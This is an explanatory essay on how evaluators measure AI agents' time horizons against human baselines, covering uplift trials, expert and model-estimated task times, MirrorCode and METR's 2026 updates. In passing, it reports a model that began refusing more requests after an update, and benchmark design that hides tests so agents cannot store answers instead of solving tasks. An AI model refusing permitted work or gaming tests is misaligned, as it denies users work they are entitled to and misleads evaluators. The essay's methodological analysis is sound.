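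An evaluator could measure the change by giving old tasks to new people with similar qualifications. Suppose the evaluator had timed three people on each of 30 tasks in 2024, using different people for every task, and now repeated this with 90 new people. If individual times vary as much as METR estimated for its baseliners, the ratio of times between the two periods would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.26, which is precise enough to detect or rule out a 2.5-fold slowdown.

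### What counts as unaided?

Rules on AI use differ between studies, so two human baselines can measure different things. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies, most often on biological risks. Some of these studies limited the comparison group to basic internet search, while others gave it access to human experts or other software. Even the 2025 developer trial allowed search engines, some of which use AI in the background. One interviewee noted that anyone with an internet connection can probably get AI, whereas patients in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug.

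| Study | AI use by the people | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST | Forbidden, with screen recordings as a check | AI alone against unaided people |
| PaperBench | Assistants such as ChatGPT allowed | AI alone against people with AI |
| TasteVal | An agent wrote all the code, but people had to design and interpret the experiments | Research judgement, with the same coding help for both |

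RE-Bench and TasteVal both compare agents with machine learning experts. RE-Bench's experts did both the research and the engineering in 2024, with any AI help limited to the models of that time, while TasteVal's experts in 2026 had to leave the programming to Claude Opus 4.8. Treating the agents' stronger results on TasteVal as a continuation of RE-Bench's trend is therefore misleading, because the human baseline changed too.

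TasteVal's rule lets experts who are out of practice at programming without AI take part without lowering the human score. It doesn't protect against a loss of research skill, though. Experts who usually plan experiments with AI might do worse when they have to plan alone.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested several ways to enforce a ban on AI use, such as lending people restricted laptops or blocking websites. Another idea was an amnesty after the study, in which people could admit to using AI without penalty so that researchers could exclude their results. These measures address cheating, but not the problem of developers who decline to take part because of the ban.

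### Comparing a newer model with an older one

All participants in METR's most recent experiment could use AI. In this pilot, which METR published in November 2026, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

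People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a reported speed-up of 1.8 times.

This design avoids the worst problems of the developer trials. Nobody has to give up AI, so its keenest users have less reason to refuse to take part. METR chooses the task, so participants can't withhold tasks that AI does best. The design also produces a result when a task is too hard for AI alone or too tedious for a person alone.

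The 1.8 comes from only one task, of a kind that suits AI well because a computer can immediately measure whether a script has become faster. Speed-ups could be much smaller on work that needs a colleague's approval. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, which proposes the same kind of comparison, warns that tasks drawn from the work engineers are paid for today will tend to show larger gains than engineers get overall, because AI companies train new models to do that work. The work also changes, because engineers stop doing by hand whatever the last model automated.

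The pilot's result also cannot replace an unaided baseline, because a 1.8-fold speedup over Opus 4.6 is compatible with different speedups over unaided work. If people using Opus 4.6 were twice as fast as unaided people on this task, people using Fable 5 would be 3.6 times as fast as unaided people. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down by 19%, as AI did in the 2025 trial, people using Fable 5 would be about 1.5 times as fast as unaided people.

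Evaluators could link a series of such experiments, as economists link yearly price indexes. If people with some later model were 1.5 times as fast as people with Fable 5, they would be 2.7 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. But the speed-up may depend on the performance level used to measure it, since late improvements usually take longer than early ones. Any error in one link also carries over to all the later ones. Both models must also stay the same during each comparison. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had seen a model begin to refuse more requests after an update that didn't change its name.

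An evaluator needs at least one comparison with people working without AI to express the whole series in hours of unaided work. The essay suggests taking tasks that people were timed on before AI tools were common, such as METR's, and timing people with AI on them now. This would work only for a while, because the best agents can already do most of those tasks alone, and a person who hands the task to an agent and waits adds nothing that the experiment can measure.

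The same essay estimates that testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000, for 50 tasks that take a person with AI about an hour each. That is a small fraction of what METR spent on unaided baselines, but using two or three engineers per task would multiply the cost, and engineers can't repeat a task with the next model because they would remember the solution. Running the agent alone on the same 50 tasks would add little to the cost and would show whether the people were still contributing or the experiment was only comparing two agents.

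## What replaces a measured baseline when tasks take people weeks?

Timing people on week-long tasks is expensive, even if enough of them agree to work without AI. Suppose an evaluator wants three successful attempts at each of 100 tasks, each attempt takes 40 hours, and baseliners earn $100 an hour. The 300 attempts would cost $1.2 million. If half of all attempts fail and failures take as long as successes, the evaluator would have to pay for 600 attempts, or $2.4 million.

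| Assumption | Attempts | Hours of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds | 300 | 12,000 | $1.2 million |
| Half fail | 600 | 24,000 | $2.4 million |
| Half fail, with METR's success and speed bonuses | 600 | 24,000 | $3.4 million |
| Four in five fail | 1,500 | 60,000 | $6.0 million |

The last row is not far-fetched, since METR's curve for its own baseliners predicts a success rate of only 22% on 16-hour tasks.

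The work would also take a long time. The 24,000 hours in the second row are about 16 times what people spent on all of HCAST. Twenty baseliners working full-time would need 30 weeks, and if horizons doubled every 110 days, the best agents' horizon would nearly quadruple in that time. Evaluators have therefore turned to cheaper, faster substitutes.

### How METR ran out of measured tasks

Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have no valid measured time. More than four fifths of the tasks of eight hours or more lack one, compared with only about a fifth of the shorter tasks.

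The shortage became obvious in February 2026, when METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every 110 days. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in METR's suite with listed times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, leaving only five that it never solved.

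Since May, METR has called measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable, and the time-horizon formula shows why. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. With the slope of 0.7 from the earlier examples, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would solve about 57% of 30-hour tasks, and an agent with an 80-hour horizon would solve about 73%. On ten such tasks, the first agent would solve about six and the second about seven, so chance could easily hide the twofold difference in their horizons.

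### Expert estimates and quality-check times

When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses either expert estimates or the times of people who tried the task during a quality check.

An expert estimate takes minutes or hours to produce, but the expert may guess too low. Software projects usually overrun their estimates, and someone who already knows the solution can easily underestimate how long someone else would take to find it. Low estimates make agents look weaker, because an agent that solves a 40-hour task gets credit for only 20 hours if the expert guessed 20. Experts can also guess too high, particularly if the evaluator pays more for longer tasks. METR often needs an estimate because nobody succeeded at the task, so it has no successful attempt to check the estimate against.

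A quality-check time at least comes from someone who did the work. But the tester also spends time looking for faults, and may lose hours to a missing file that METR later supplies to everyone else, so the recorded time is too long. A tester who has discussed the task with its designer, however, may finish sooner than a newcomer. Often there is only one tester, so the human time for the task can depend on how fast that person works.

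### Project histories

If the task is to build something that people have already built, the original project's history gives some idea of the effort. Developers usually keep dated records of every change to their code, but the dates show elapsed time, which can be much longer than working time. If a programmer spends eight hours a week on a project for ten weeks, the work takes 80 hours, but an evaluator who counted ten 40-hour weeks would record 400.

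Project histories can also leave out much of the work, such as reading, discussion and failed experiments, which is why METR scaled up its estimates for the NanoGPT contest. Even if the records are complete, contributors usually know the project's code well, so their times are likely to be shorter than a newcomer's.

### Adding up timed parts

An evaluator could instead split a long task into parts, time different people on each, and add up the times. This shortens each attempt and probably means fewer people give up.

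Adding up the times for separate parts of a task can overestimate how long one person would take, because every newcomer has to learn the project. Suppose ten people each spend 75 minutes learning the codebase and then four hours on their part. Their times add up to 52.5 hours, but one newcomer doing the whole job would learn the codebase only once and finish in about 41 hours.

Adding up the times for a project's parts can also give too low a total, because nobody has timed the work of dividing up the project and fitting the parts together. Using geometric means lowers the total further, because the time for many parts depends on the ordinary averages, which are about 25% longer than the geometric means on METR's tasks.

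How well the method works depends on how separate the parts are. Cotra observes that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to share, because each step depends on the one before. A simple browser game that takes a day to build is slightly easier to divide, though whoever writes the game's rules will keep needing to change how it handles the player's input. A month-long project divides fairly naturally, and splitting it among several people may be the fastest way to finish it.

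But if the parts really are separate, the project may be no harder for an agent than its longest part. Cotra suspects many large software projects are mostly collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. She doubts this is entirely true, because dividing a six-month project into parts that people could complete without seeing the whole might itself take two months.

One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need for a task, instead of the time one person would need. A project that takes one person a year but a team two months would count as a two-month task. This is probably a better measure of how much of the work has to happen in sequence. It would not make baselines cheaper, because the evaluator would have to hire the whole team.

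### Estimates by language models

Language models can estimate human times for hundreds of tasks almost immediately. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used such estimates for a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems and found that the time horizons of models released between June 2023 and February 2026 doubled roughly every five months. It called this fairly consistent with METR's doubling time of about seven months, but that figure covers the period since 2019. On METR's newer tasks, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, or 4.3 months, so the two results agree better over similar periods.

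This agreement is encouraging for the trend, but it doesn't validate the estimates, because overestimating or underestimating every task by the same factor would not change the doubling time. A more worrying possibility is that models give longer time estimates to tasks that are difficult for models. Success would then fall smoothly as the estimated human time rose, even if people could do some of the "long" tasks quickly. *WeirdML Time Horizons* acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much of one pattern in its results was an artifact of the estimates.

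### How accurate are the estimates?

The most useful check so far compares expert estimates with measured times on METR's own tasks. The typical errors in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply that, for a task that really takes 40 hours, four in five expert estimates would fall between 10 and 160 hours, and four in five baseliners' times would fall between 13 and 120 hours.

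By this measure, an expert's guess is not much worse than one person's week of work, and it costs far less. If two experts guessed independently, the geometric mean of their guesses would be about as accurate as a single timed attempt. But averaging reduces only random errors. If both experts tend to underestimate unfamiliar work, their average will too. Errors may also be similar across related tasks, and METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to only about 80 families.

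Estimates can also be consistently too high or too low, as the SWE-bench Verified labels for short tasks seem to have been. METR could correct for such an error on short tasks, but with so few measured times above eight hours, nobody knows whether week-long estimates need the same correction.

An evaluator could find out by timing people on a sample of the long tasks. Suppose the evaluator collects k successful times on each of m tasks and compares them with the expert estimates. If errors are independent and as large as METR's analysis suggests, the average bias in the estimates would be uncertain by a factor of

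F = e^(1.96 · √(1.05² + 0.78²/k) / √m),

where 1.05 and 0.78 are the standard deviations of the estimates and of individual baseliners' times, in natural logarithms. Thirty successful 40-hour attempts would cost $120,000, plus the cost of failures. Three attempts at each of ten tasks would give an F of 2.0, but one attempt at each of 30 tasks would give 1.6. Spreading the attempts over more tasks is better because the estimates vary more than the people do. The sample would still miss any task that nobody managed to finish.

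### MirrorCode: rebuilding whole programs

Epoch AI believes the longest tasks in *MirrorCode*, a benchmark it developed with METR, would take an engineer without AI months. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original with any input, observe the output, and read the documentation and some example tests. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the code.

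The 25 target programs include compression tools, programming-language interpreters and software for biologists. A computer scores each attempt by comparing its output with the original program's on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests from the agent, because an agent that knew them all could store the right answers instead of writing a working program. An attempt succeeds only if its output matches exactly on every test.

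One target is gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so they did not strictly solve the task, though Epoch AI reasonably regards them as nearly perfect.

The human time here is a judgement rather than a measurement, and its range of two to 17 weeks spans 3.1 doublings. If the engineer's version were as long as the original, the engineer would have to write 1,600 lines every working day to finish in two weeks, or about 190 to finish in 17. Two weeks therefore looks optimistic unless a much shorter program would be enough.

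Even an estimate this uncertain can support some conclusions. At $100 an hour, 2 to 17 weeks of human work would cost $8,000 to $68,000, so Opus 4.7 was at least 30 times cheaper across that range. But the range is too wide to determine a time horizon, because we can't tell whether the model completed a two-week task or a four-month one.

Proper baselines for the hardest tasks would be very expensive. For a single task, three attempts of three months each would cost about $156,000 at $100 an hour, roughly as much as METR spent on baselining for its earlier suite.

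Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%. Every model still failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The 19-day run cost $2,600. Nobody has measured how often people would pass every test, so there is no human score to compare with the 56%. Even a careful engineer might miss a rare case in one of the hidden tests.

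Training data may also have helped the models, because most of the targets are open-source programs that they have probably seen. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that models rebuilt several programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on others with signs of it. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it contributed.

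The more important limit is that the original program gives the agent an unusually exact specification. An agent can check any doubtful case by running the original, whereas a developer building something new often has to ask a customer or guess. Cotra thinks agents already had horizons above 100 hours on some extremely well-specified software tasks when METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on METR's own suite. MirrorCode is good evidence that agents can sustain weeks' worth of programming, but its results don't belong in METR's trend because the tasks are of a different kind.

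### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's time horizons in November 2026, in an update that also tested models on professional judgement. Newsroom America reports that the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. An appendix to the update covers both difficulty estimation and baselining.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have time horizons of about a work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, her guess was over 100 hours on tasks like those in METR's older suite. If a work week means 40 hours, the reported horizon is well above her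 January forecast and well below her March guess.

The new doubling time of about 110 days does not show that progress has sped up, because it lies between the two doubling times that METR had already found on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The original paper gave a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019, although press reports compare the new figure with a doubling every four months on the original chart.

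A horizon of 40 hours is also longer than any task in the previous suite, so it must depend heavily on the added tasks. The human times for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in that suite were already estimates, so the 40-hour figure is probably based mostly on estimates too. The horizon would be about 20 hours if those estimates were twice the true times, and about 80 hours if they were half the true times.

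An error of that size matters much more for recent progress than for the long-run trend. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours takes 9.4 doublings, and a twofold error would add or remove only one. Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 40 hours takes 1.7 doublings, so the same error could mean 0.7 or 2.7 doublings since February. Forty hours is also inside Opus 4.6's confidence interval, so these two horizons alone are weak evidence of any improvement. Showing that GPT-6 Astra is more capable requires comparing the two models on the same tasks.

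Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. The November update has an appendix of diagnostics. A diagnostic plot can show whether tasks become harder for AI as their listed human times increase. If models succeeded at least as often on the 40-hour tasks as on the 10-hour ones, the time estimates might be too long, or the extra hours might be routine work that adds little difficulty for an agent. An evaluator would have to time people on some of those tasks to find out which.
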